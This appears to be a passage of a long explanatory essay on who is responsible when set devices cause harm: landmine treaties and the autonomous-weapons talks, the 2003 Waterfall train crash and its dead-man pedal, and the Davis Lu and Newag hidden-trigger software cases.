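Under the standard, a mine can also kill someone without anyone having broken a rule. This could happen if fighting is still going on after five months, the army has given its warnings and taken every other feasible precaution, and a child dies after stepping on one of the ten remaining mines. The duty to clear "without delay" begins only when active hostilities end. The army knew when it laid the field that about ten mines might remain, and the treaty permitted it to lay them.

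### The Ottawa Convention and the soldier who watches

Members of the Ottawa Convention agree never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined areas under their jurisdiction or control within ten years, though other members can grant extensions for clearance. A member has to clear its own land even if an invader mined it.

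The Ottawa Convention defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The Protocol uses the same phrase but covers only mines "primarily" designed to work that way. The Convention omits that word, so a state cannot escape the ban by claiming that a mine has some other main purpose.

The same weapon can be lawful or banned, because the definition depends on what sets the mine off. The Claymore is a curved plate of explosive that sprays steel balls in one direction. If a soldier lies behind it and sets it off with a hand-held device when he sees an enemy patrol, it falls outside the Convention, because the patrol's presence did not set it off. If he runs a tripwire from it and leaves, he has laid a banned mine. With the hand-held device, the Claymore has no pre-set trigger, because a person looks at the target and decides whether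 to fire. He can hold his fire when a shepherd appears, and if he does not, an investigator knows whom to question.

The Protocol treats the tripwire version more leniently. An army may use it outside a fenced area for up to 72 hours, provided the unit that placed it stays close by and soldiers monitor the area to keep civilians out. The drafters evidently thought that, for those three days, nearby soldiers could make up for a wire that anyone can trip.

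The Ottawa ban has a large exception for mines designed to explode under vehicles. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* notes that armies may still use these mines if they follow the general laws of war. The exception also covers anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices, which go off when someone tampers with the mine, although that person may be a curious child. The ban also does little to protect civilians in vehicles, such as a family driving a loaded truck to market.

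### Punishment and help for victims

Under Article 14 of the Protocol, states must punish people who, in breach of its rules, "wilfully kill or cause serious injury to civilians". The word "wilfully" excludes many cases. An engineer officer who never files the map of his minefield has broken the rules, and someone may well die ten years later because the map is missing, but it is hard to call that killing wilful. In related war-crimes cases, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took "wilfully" to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence.

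The Ottawa Convention makes more people criminally liable, because Article 9 requires penal sanctions for anything the Convention prohibits. A factory manager can therefore be guilty of making mines that nobody has yet laid.

The Protocol has no article on help for victims. Article 6 of the Ottawa Convention requires each member "in a position to do so" to assist with the care, rehabilitation and social and economic reintegration of mine victims. A woman who loses a leg to a mine laid thirty years ago does not have to find out which army laid it or prove that anyone was careless, and she probably couldn't. But the army that laid it owes her nothing in particular under the Convention. Her own government and foreign donors pay if they judge they can afford to.

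### The European withdrawals and Ukraine

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020. Because the total includes casualties from explosive remnants, even full compliance with the mine ban would not have prevented all of the harm.

Five European countries have left the Ottawa Convention: the withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. In a joint statement in March 2025, the Polish and Baltic defence ministers argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed the freedom to choose new weapons. Russia never joined the Convention and has mined Ukraine heavily. Finland's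 land border with Russia is more than 1,300 kilometres long, and a minefield can slow an attacker where there are too few soldiers to do so. All five governments said they would still respect the laws of war and protect civilians.

Another point in their favour is that a country mining its own border has stronger reasons than an invader to keep good maps, because it expects to clear the field itself and the civilians most at risk are its own voters. The case against them is that maps of mines laid in a hurry, under fire, are the most likely to go missing, and that a ban will be weakest when it is most needed if members leave when war looks likely. The five are still bound by Amended Protocol II. Its rules on fences, records and expiry mattered little to them while they had no anti-personnel mines to lay, but are now the main treaty limits on how they may use such mines.

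Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because if a member is at war when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal takes effect only after the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the Convention instead. The argument for suspension is that circumstances had changed fundamentally since Ukraine ratified the Convention in 2005, because a neighbour that uses mines on an enormous scale had invaded. Other members and anti-mine campaigners objected that the Convention has no provision for suspension and applies "under any circumstances", and that suspending it during a war achieves what the withdrawal clause was written to prevent.

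The objectors have the better case on the Convention's wording. The Convention governs weapons of war and expressly addresses withdrawal in wartime, so it can hardly have been meant to let states escape their obligations because of war. Ukraine's complaint is stronger as a matter of fairness, since the Convention binds the country under attack but not its attacker. Amended Protocol II binds both Ukraine and Russia in either case.

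### How far an autonomous weapon resembles a mine

An autonomous weapon uses cameras, radar and software in place of a landmine's pressure plate. In September 2026, a group of government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. Such a weapon must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes and criticises this description.

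Before the group adopted those words, its chair stated for the record how the group understood them, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. If personnel pick out a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, they have determined the targets themselves. If they specify only a class of targets, and the weapon selects which objects in that class to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous. An officer who orders a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a valley is doing much the same thing as a sapper who lays an anti-vehicle mine, because both set the condition for an attack without choosing the particular vehicles that will meet it.

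The resemblance is weaker in other respects. A mine threatens only people who come to it, while a drone searches for targets, so its setter exposes everyone in the search area. The drone usually flies for only minutes or hours, and someone may be able to recall it, whereas a mine may remain active for fifty years. The drone's trigger condition can also be far more discriminating than a pressure plate, which makes it harder for the setter to understand. A sapper can state in kilograms what sets off his mine, but neither an officer launching a drone trained on pictures of tanks nor the engineers who trained it can list everything its software might classify as a tank.

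It may also be unclear who the setter is. In the EJIL: Talk! piece, Aurel Sari describes a network in which one sensor finds a candidate target, an analytical program processes the data and a weapon somewhere else fires. These roles can change with the circumstances. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. The adopted wording covers components "operating together", which Sari considers looser, though the chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing. If Sari is right, a sensor whose operators never thought of it as part of a weapon could become part of one during an attack.

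The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) summarises an essay by the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz that begins with two incidents in Ukraine. Near Bakhmut, a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants after AI identified the targets. Later, a Russian drone steered by an Nvidia chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the Bakhmut weapon's effect in a selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

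Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats such incidents as evidence that it is becoming harder to hold anyone accountable. Kokhanovskyy's remark suggests otherwise, because someone who launches a weapon knowing that it will kill everything in an area has decided to kill everything there, and cannot blame the software if that includes a farmer. The Zaporizhzhia deaths could be a harder case if the people who launched the drone expected it to hit something else.

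### The Red Cross's proposals

That August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, used its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to propose two additions to the experts' text. One would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted wording comes straight from the mine treaties. The ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawfully killing soldiers as well as civilians. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, but they may look very like soldiers who are still fighting.

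The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, whose status doesn't depend on how they are being used at the time. Many other objects become lawful targets only because of their current use. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to its ordinary passengers. If someone arms a weapon against the bus while it is carrying troops, the weapon may strike after the civilians have returned.

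This second restriction has a drawback that the ICRC's paper does not discuss. An army could not send such a weapon against a farmhouse that enemy troops had turned into a command post, even if it had given the order only five minutes earlier. Governments that oppose new limits also see advantages in the technology. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia argued that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That might be true for weapons aimed at tanks. The ICRC's argument is stronger for weapons aimed at people, because a camera records only a man's posture, and whether he is surrendering depends on his intent.

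### What governments agreed, and what they did not

Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft from December, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Peru was still praising that principle when the group discussed its draft final report, according to another United Nations transcript. Under this principle, a commander has no defence merely because the drone chose the target. But the principle does not identify which person is responsible, and the draft's solution, a "responsible chain of human command and control", may include a great many people.

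Much of the rest of the draft borrows from the law of mines. Under the draft, states should limit how long a weapon operates, the area it operates in and how many attacks it makes. People should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should destroy or disable itself. As a further safeguard, which mines do not need, a weapon should not be able to significantly change its mission parameters without a human, including by learning as it goes.

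The version the group adopted on 4 September 2026 was weaker than some members wanted. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) reports, from an account based on anonymous sources, that during the last 15 hours of talks US and Russian diplomats cut a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying the *Washington Post*, adds that the two countries forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Austria complained openly that important paragraphs had been removed. The ICRC had called the provision on predictability essential.

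Those deletions affect who answers for mistakes. If the rules require a predictable weapon, an officer who launches an unpredictable one breaks them at launch, and a prosecutor or claimant can point to that breach. Without the requirement, the same officer can more easily argue that he used an approved weapon in an approved way and was unlucky. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nonetheless judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

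The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva in November to decide whether to start negotiations. Its 128 member states work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough. At about two in the morning on the last night, a compromise text still included the word "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which favours a treaty, reports that Russia objected and that both had been removed by 3.30.

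The conference gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a mandate for negotiations. Until the experts finish, an army that uses an autonomous weapon is accountable under the general laws of war.

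### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers doubt that general law, or any law, can fairly assign blame for what these weapons do. Andreas Matthias set out the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which concerns learning machines of all kinds. We hold the user of a machine responsible because he knows how it will behave and can decide whether and how to use it. We hold the manufacturer responsible if the machine does not behave as specified. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory weakens both grounds, because its behaviour comes partly from experiences that nobody chose. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

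Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender, and asked who would be to blame.

The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft would sometimes choose the wrong target, and in any case they built it to make choices they could not foresee. The commander ordered the mission, but the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less his orders determine what it attacks. Blaming him would mean punishing him for a decision the aircraft made. Sparrow thought that nobody can punish the aircraft either, because a machine cannot suffer. He also held that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for each wrongful death, so it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can be responsible for the deaths it causes.

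The aircraft's unpredictability is a reason not to blame its setter only if the setter does not understand what triggers an attack. A sapper cannot predict who will tread on his mine, but nobody thinks this relieves him of blame, because he knows exactly what the mine responds to. The draft's ban on weapons rewriting their own missions in flight would therefore remove many of the cases that worried Matthias, but not all. A classifier that stopped learning before launch can still mistake a surrendering soldier for a fighting one, for reasons nobody can reconstruct.

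### Replies to the argument

One reply traces the blame back to the launch. An officer who launches a weapon near civilians, knowing that he cannot predict what it will attack, can be blamed for running that risk. Sparrow considered a version of this reply and thought it unfair to the commander. But it seems unfair only if the commander had good reason to trust the weapon or no real choice about using it. If his superiors gave him an aircraft with an excellent test record and ordered him to fly it, the people who approved it should be blamed instead.

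*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) generalises that thought. It argues that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not built into the technology. Armies decide whether to keep logs, who signs off a weapon and how much testing is enough, and a general who authorises a weapon that nobody can investigate can be held responsible for that choice. The argument is convincing for gaps that better procedures would close. It is less convincing for Sparrow's aircraft if every institution did its job and the weapon still bombed the column, unless approving a weapon capable of an inexplicable massacre is always negligent. Sparrow could accept that view and say it is his own conclusion.

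The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has a different reply: human soldiers leave accountability gaps too. When pilots bomb a wedding by honest mistake, nobody goes to prison, so he thinks the fair comparison is between two imperfect systems. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) concedes that the existing gap is even wider than Heller describes, but argues that nobody should accept it as inevitable. It also doubts that the two gaps can be cleanly compared, because autonomous weapons work alongside crewed ones and AI programs that advise people on targets. Heller is right that a gap alone does not justify banning a weapon, but his reply does not show that anyone answers for the surrendering soldiers.

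Command responsibility seems to offer an existing answer. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if three conditions are met. He knew or should have known that they were committing or about to commit the crimes, he did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or punish them, and the crimes resulted from his failure to control the forces properly. The "should have known" standard is close to negligence, an unusually low bar for a war crime.

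The doctrine makes a commander answer for crimes that his subordinates commit, however, and a drone cannot commit a crime because it has no guilty mind. If no human subordinate committed one either, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish. Prosecutors would have to charge him as the person who carried out the attack, and the Statute generally requires intent and knowledge for that. Most lawyers take this to exclude recklessness. A commander who thought there was a one-in-five chance that the drone would hit a school might therefore escape conviction in The Hague, although a national court that accepts recklessness could convict him.

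Even so, the reasoning behind the doctrine would apply to many cases if lawmakers extended it to machines. Suppose a drone's software mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier on Monday, and the commander reads the report that evening. If he launches the same model unchanged on Tuesday, he knows what it may do. His position resembles Miller's after waking, since only the first accident was a surprise. Because thousands of drones may run the same software, one report can put every commander who uses it on notice, provided somebody investigates and passes the report on. The December draft would require states to have effective procedures for investigating and reporting such incidents, and this requirement therefore matters as much as the draft's statement of principle about machines.

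The state can still be held responsible for the first accident. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation, if the case demands it, for violating the Conventions or the Protocol. A claimant does not generally have to identify a guilty officer but must show a violation, and a reasonable mistake may not be one. This would not satisfy Sparrow, because a state can pay compensation without anyone being blamed for the deaths. The mine treaties suggest that blame matters less than he supposed for some purposes, since they require whoever controls mined land to fence and clear it without first deciding who was at fault.

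Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new rules along these lines, with enforceable duties for states that deploy unpredictable weapons. He would also make the companies that develop them liable, which the December draft does not do. A company's engineers choose the training data and the confidence score at which the weapon treats a shape as a target, so they set part of the trigger condition long before any officer arms the weapon. The Ottawa Convention already requires its members to punish people who make mines.

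## Dead-man switches on a train and in a company network

The dead-man switch in a train's cab is meant to protect people, but it can do harm by failing to activate when the driver collapses, unlike spring guns and mines, which do harm by going off. Seven people died when this happened south of Sydney in 2003. In 2019 a software developer hid a dead-man switch in his employer's network in Ohio to punish the company, and it worked as he had planned. Both switches were designed to activate when a human signal stopped, as are nuclear systems meant to retaliate if commanders fall silent.

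### How the pedal should have stopped the train

A four-car Tangara train left Waterfall station in New South Wales at 7.12 on the morning of 31 January 2003, carrying 47 passengers, a driver and a guard. About 90 seconds later it overturned on a curve and hit a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died. The Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, one of two official inquiries in the state, put the train's speed at about 117 km/h on a curve where it would tip over at about 110.

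The other inquiry was a Special Commission led by Peter McInerney, a judge. He found that the driver had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest, according to NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*. He ruled out deliberate conduct by the driver and any fault in the train apart from its dead-man system.

A Tangara driver could keep the brakes off by twisting the handle of the power controller and holding it there, or by resting one or both feet on a pedal and keeping it in a central position. If he did neither, the system cut the power and applied the emergency brakes. Pressing the pedal too hard had the same effect as letting it go, so the system should have stopped the train whether the driver's foot slipped off or slumped heavily forward.

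The dead-man pedal did not detect that a driver was unconscious if his foot stayed in place. Investigators had three police officers of the driver's height and build act unconscious in a simulator. Anyone heavier than 110 kg who sat with both feet forward on the pedal held it in the safe position with the weight of his legs alone. The driver had weighed about 118 kg. An officer could also hold the pedal there with one foot and his legs crossed, or with a knee or shoe wedged against the cab fittings. The investigators repeated some of these tests on a moving train and got similar results.

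The way the pedal was sprung made this easier. On the trains the investigators measured, a driver needed 84 to 96 newtons of force to set the pedal but only 39 to 54 newtons to keep it there, roughly the weight of a 4 to 5.5 kg bag. State Rail, the public body that ran the trains, had never specified a minimum for the holding force, which was the one that mattered once a driver had passed out.

A stiffer pedal would have caused other problems. Drivers had already reported injuries resembling repetitive strain from the dead-man controls, and a pedal that tires a healthy driver will sometimes stop the train when nothing is wrong. It also gives him a reason to disable it, as some drivers evidently did. Investigators found marks under the driver's desk where someone had wedged the stick of a signalling flag against the pedal, and similar marks in all 29 other cars they sampled. In eight of those,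 someone had added a gum-like substance, apparently for grip. Investigators found nothing to suggest that the driver who died had ever done this. If he had, some of the blame would have been his, because he would have disabled the device himself.

### Inspections that could not find the fault

No part of the pedal had broken. After the crash the investigators tested the wrecked train's dead-man system and it worked correctly.

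For years, State Rail's inspections had indicated that the pedal worked. Drivers checked its basic operation every morning, and an engineer tested it every 90 days. The only test procedure investigators could document was that the engineer pressed the pedal down until a light came on. This showed that a conscious person could keep the brakes off, but not that the brakes would come on if the driver lost consciousness, which is the only reason for having the pedal. The manuals also contained no standard for measuring the forces involved.

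State Rail did no preventive maintenance on the foot control because it considered the number of failures insignificant. But that number mostly reflected false firings, because a pedal that brakes when it shouldn't will draw complaints within a day. A pedal's inability to detect an incapacitated driver may go unnoticed for twenty years, until a driver collapses. Rail Express' *NSW State Rail failed to manage safety* (2004) quotes the investigators' wider criticism that the organisation relied on "accident trends to identify risks". Such trends would reveal this kind of failure only after a crash.

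### What State Rail knew

In November 1988, the year the Tangara train entered service, a State Rail driving instructor wrote to the project manager that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring". He added that jamming his feet under the cab heater had the same effect.

The manufacturer, Goninan, replied in December 1990 that it could not reproduce the problem. In March 1991 it conceded that a person could in theory hold the pedal down by the weight of his legs, but said he would have to weigh more than 115 kg. State Rail therefore had a specific figure almost twelve years before the accident and could have weighed its drivers. The driver at Waterfall exceeded that figure by about three kilograms. The threshold should also have caused concern because very heavy people are more prone to heart disease, which can make a driver collapse, so the pedal was least reliable for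 the drivers most likely to need it.

A consultant told the Special Commission that he had warned of the danger in 1994 and 1999 and recommended a second device to check that the driver was alert, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2003), a left-wing news outlet that followed the hearings. A State Rail committee rejected his recommendation, reasoning that the train's motion would shake an unconscious driver's foot off the pedal.

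Anyone could have checked that claim with a heavy volunteer in an empty cab, as the police officers later did. If a reasonable test had misled the committee, its error would have been an honest mistake, but McInerney found that "no appropriate testing was carried out". Railway Gazette reports that he also criticised managers for ignoring an incident in Victoria with a very similar pedal. Their standard response was that such an accident could not happen in New South Wales.

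### Relying on a safeguard known to be faulty

Goninan's solicitors submitted that nobody can design a dead-man pedal without limits, and that State Rail's specification had not required one. They were probably right on the first point, and this makes the case against State Rail clearer, because an operator that knows its pedal will miss some collapses has to guard against them in another way.

The Ministry's investigators found that several of State Rail's other precautions, including its medical procedures, rested on the assumption that the dead-man system was infallible. The medical examiners did not detect the driver's heart condition, although a post-mortem found that one of the two arteries supplying his heart was 90% blocked. State Rail treated the risk of driver incapacitation as covered because it had a pedal. An operator without one might have insisted on stricter medical examinations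 or put a second person in the cab.

The other designated protection was the guard, who sat at the far end of the train with an emergency brake and had perhaps a minute to use it. He would have had to notice the speed, realise that the driver was not going to slow down, probably try to call him, and then stop the train on his own authority. Nobody had trained him for that. Trains often exceeded the limit on that stretch, he was tired, and some guards were reluctant to challenge a driver. He admitted that he recognised the danger only when the train failed to brake at the usual place, and by then it was too late.

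State Rail's fault differs from that of Miller, who created a danger and walked away from it. State Rail did not cause the driver's heart attack, but it had taken on the job of protecting passengers from the consequences. It assumed the pedal did this, despite evidence in its files that for some drivers it did not. It is to blame for continuing to rely on the pedal after the warnings, much as a cottage buyer is legally to blame for knowingly leaving a spring gun armed, although the danger with the pedal was that it might not trigger.

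### Whom the inquiry held responsible

McInerney cleared the driver, who had "not contributed to the accident through recklessness or carelessness", according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Australia* (2004). He attributed the guard's inaction mainly to poor training. He criticised management most strongly, calling its "cursory attitude" towards a critical piece of safety equipment indefensible. Within days the government sacked a former deputy chief executive and the head of the Tangara project.

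The Ministry's investigators spread responsibility more widely. Six of the twenty organisational factors they listed concern the rail safety regulator, which had too few resources and had not made sure that State Rail's defences against a driver's collapse worked. Another factor was that nobody had clearly assigned accountability for fixing a known fault in the dead-man system.

That last finding largely explains why individuals are hard to blame. The instructor who understood the problem could not redesign the pedal. Senior people could have ordered a redesign, but the state premier, Bob Carr, said that none of the seven chief executives or three transport ministers who served between 1988 and 2003 had been told about the problem. If so, they were not reckless, but they may still have been negligent, because an organisation's leaders are supposed to find out when warnings about emergency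 brakes are not reaching them. An expert panel's review, included in *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident Final Report* (McInerney, 2005), found serious deficiencies in how State Rail identified hazards and assessed risks.

The World Socialist Web Site said the sackings made scapegoats of managers whom the government had ordered to cut costs. It put the price of fitting the extra alertness devices at more than $33 million. Cost may well have influenced the decision, but it cannot explain the failure to test the pedal, because a test would have been cheap.

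Christine Ludmon, whose husband died in the crash, wanted penalties for named people. She wrote to Carr that if her own incompetence had killed six innocent people, "I would have been locked up". The opposition leader read her letter to parliament, as recorded in NSW Legislative Assembly Hansard's *Transport Legislation Amendment (Implementation of Waterfall Rail Inquiry Recommendations) Bill* (2005). Her complaint has force, because a lone mechanic who knew that a brake might fail and sent the vehicle out anyway would have been much easier to prosecute than an institution in which one person knew of the danger and another had the power to act on it.

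### Would another device have saved them?

The consultant recommended a vigilance control, which requires the driver to take a new action at intervals, such as pressing a button. If he does not, it shows a light, then sounds an alarm, then applies the brakes, even if his slumped body is keeping steady pressure on the controls.

A vigilance control would have had to act quickly to save the train, because the driver had probably applied full power about 70 seconds before it overturned. Only the more sophisticated controls, which respond to speed and to the driver's use of the other controls, could complete their cycle in under 60 seconds. A study for the Special Commission concluded that the type on some of State Rail's intercity trains would have prevented the accident. A simple timer might have acted too late, so anyone who sued over the missing device would have had to show that State Rail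 should have bought the more sophisticated kind.

There were also reasonable doubts about vigilance controls on city railways. In a separate accident report, Australia's federal transport investigator, the ATSB, noted that the weight of a lower leg can hold down a foot pedal, but warned that vigilance controls may be less effective where traffic is dense and drivers are busy. This partly excuses State Rail for hesitating to buy them, but not for leaving the pedal as it was.

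After the interim report, Carr announced that State Rail's successor would fit vigilance devices to the Tangara fleet within a year. But two recommendations were still open in 2020, according to *Report No 40 Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Incident* (2020), an update from the national rail safety regulator, ONRSR. One was automatic train protection, equipment that can brake a speeding train regardless of what the driver does.

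### Davis Lu's kill switch

Davis Lu had worked since 2007 as a software developer for a company based near Cleveland, which Greig's *Chinese national who sabotaged Ohio company's systems handed four-year jail stint* identifies as Eaton, a power-management firm. After a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and his access to the company's systems, he began to sabotage them.

The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* describes what Davis Lu did to his employer's network. Some of his code kept creating new tasks without ending the old ones until the servers crashed or hung. He also deleted colleagues' profile files. Another program he wrote checked whether his account was still enabled in Active Directory, the company's central list of users, and locked everyone out if it was not. He named the program "IsDLEnabledinAD",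 short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

The malicious code was in place by 4 August 2019. On 9 September the company put Lu on leave, told him to hand in his laptop and disabled his account. The program locked out thousands of users around the world, and the company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio, dates his dismissal to 9 September, but both announcements put the end of his employment in October.

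A train driver holds down the dead-man pedal himself. Lu's program was also a dead-man switch, but his employer kept it from triggering by leaving his account enabled, and did not know it. For at least 36 days, any administrator who disabled the account while tidying up the directory could have shut down the network.

A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years. His lawyer said after the verdict that he planned to appeal.

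### What the prosecution had to prove

The offence is in section 1030(a)(5)(A) of title 18 of the US Code. It has five elements.

1. The defendant knowingly caused the transmission of a program, information, code or command. Lu wrote the code and put it on the company's network.
2. The transmission caused damage, which the statute defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Employees who cannot log in have lost the availability of the system.
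3. He intended the damage. The name of the program made this hard to deny, since it shows that Lu had his own removal in mind when he wrote it. He had called another program "Hakai", Japanese for destruction.
4. He had no authorisation to cause the damage. Lu was entitled to log in and to write code for the company, but this element concerns permission to do the harm, and nobody had given him that.
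5. The computers were "protected", which covers almost any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce. A global company's servers easily qualify.

Nothing in this list requires the transmission and the damage to happen on the same day. Lu's intent when he planted the code was decisive, as with the shooter whose victim died three months later. He could also have removed the code on any working day before 9 September.

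He intended a lockout even if he hoped to keep his job and never trigger the code, because an intention with a condition attached is still an intention. The US Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in *Holloway v. United States* (1999), a case about a carjacker who meant to shoot drivers only if they refused to give up their keys. The carjacking statute required an intent to cause death or serious harm, and the court held that his conditional intent was enough.

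The third element matters more for an insider than for a hacker. Section 1030(a)(5) also punishes reckless damage, and even some damage done without fault, but only if the person had no authorisation to access the computer. Suppose an Eaton developer with a valid login had written a clumsy security check that locked everybody out when one account closed. The company might have sacked him, but he would not have committed any of these offences. State Rail's managers, who were careless about a device they wanted to work, are much more like that developer than like Lu.

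### The administrator who disabled the account

Somebody at the company disabled Lu's account, and the lockout would not have happened on 9 September otherwise. This might suggest that the company brought the damage on itself.

A later human act can break the chain of causation if the person acts freely and knows what the act will do. Whoever disabled the account acted freely but did not know this would affect anyone except Lu. Criminal lawyers call a person used in this way an innocent agent. In the textbook example, a nurse unknowingly gives a patient medicine that somebody else has poisoned, and the poisoner is guilty of the murder.

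The case against Lu is stronger than the case against the poisoner in one respect, because Lu made someone else's act the condition for the damage, like a man who wires a gun to a door. A poisoner may not care who gives the medicine, or when. Lu chose as his trigger a step that any sensible company takes when it sends a developer home.

The answer would be less obvious if the company had discovered the code on 8 September and disabled the account anyway, because its decision would then have been free and informed. Even so, it is hard to believe that Lu would have escaped responsibility. If he did, a saboteur could make himself impossible to dismiss by telling his employer about the bomb. Judge Sherman's neighbour, who had a right of way past a spring gun, is a better guide. He could recover damages although he knew about the gun, because he was entitled to walk there, and a company is likewise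 entitled to close an employee's account. The company's knowledge would, however, change its position towards others. A customer who suffered because the company ignored a safe way to remove the code first might reasonably blame both the company and Lu.

Lu's condition was also broader than his grievance, since the program would have triggered if he had died or if an administrator had clicked on the wrong name. As a developer, he knew that accounts close for many reasons, so he could hardly have claimed that he meant to punish only a dismissal. The pedal at Waterfall had the opposite defect. It used pressure as a sign that the driver was conscious, so it did not trigger when he died and the pressure continued.

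### A bomb that never went off

A logic bomb is hidden code that does damage when a condition is met. An earlier American case shows that the criminal law may depend little on whether the bomb goes off. Rajendrasinh Makwana was a contractor at the mortgage company Fannie Mae. On the day he was dismissed in October 2008, he planted code designed to wipe the company's servers on 31 January 2009. An engineer found the code five days later, and no data was lost. A jury convicted Makwana of computer intrusion in 2010, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison, seven months less than Lu received for a lockout that affected thousands of people.

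Two sentences from different courts prove little, and Makwana's bomb would have been far more destructive. But section 1030 punishes attempts as well as completed damage, so someone who sets a trigger can be convicted even if another person finds it in time. Makwana's trigger was also simpler. It was a date, so nobody at Fannie Mae could have set off the bomb by accident, and no defence lawyer could have argued that an administrator was the real cause.

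### The Newag trains

In Poland, investigators have accused the manufacturer Newag of putting similar code in its own trains. Newag builds the Impuls, a passenger train that several regional operators use. For years some of these trains broke down without explanation, often after independent workshops had serviced them. One such workshop, SPS, hired the security research group Dragon Sector to find out why. In late 2023 Polish media published the group's conclusion that the software contained locks that disabled the trains under preset conditions, including standing still for a long period and being located at a competitor's repair yard. Railway News' *Hacked Polish Trains* (2025) describes the alleged code as a form of parts-pairing, meant to disable trains after unauthorised repairs.

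Newag said in 2023 that it had never put anything in its software to cause deliberate failures, and called the accusation slander by a competitor. In 2024 it sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, 2024). The company estimated the damage to its reputation at €1.37 million (Railway Supply, *IT Scandal Surrounding Newag Trains*, 2024).

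The copyright case opened on 28 August 2024. According to the blog mjd.id.au (2024), Newag accepted that the researchers had not modified the software in the trains' onboard controllers. That concession makes it harder for the company to argue that the researchers planted the code they claimed to have found, but it does not establish who wrote the code or why. In March 2025, Railway News still described the affair as a legal dispute over allegations.

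If the allegations are true, a mechanic who replaced a part or parked a train in the wrong yard was in the same position as the administrator at Eaton. He was doing his ordinary job, and the train stopped because someone had decided in advance that it should. He would also have seemed to be at fault, since the train had run well until he worked on it. An operator who saw only the timing might have stopped using independent workshops, and whoever installed the hidden lock would then have recovered its cost without anyone discovering it.

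Unlike Lu, a manufacturer that wrote the software might be able to argue in its defence that the buyer agreed to the lock. A company might, for example, knowingly buy AI chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. But a buyer cannot agree to a condition that the seller has concealed, so the operators' consent would depend on what Newag had told them as well as on what the code did.

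## Automatic nuclear retaliation and the ethics of arming a device

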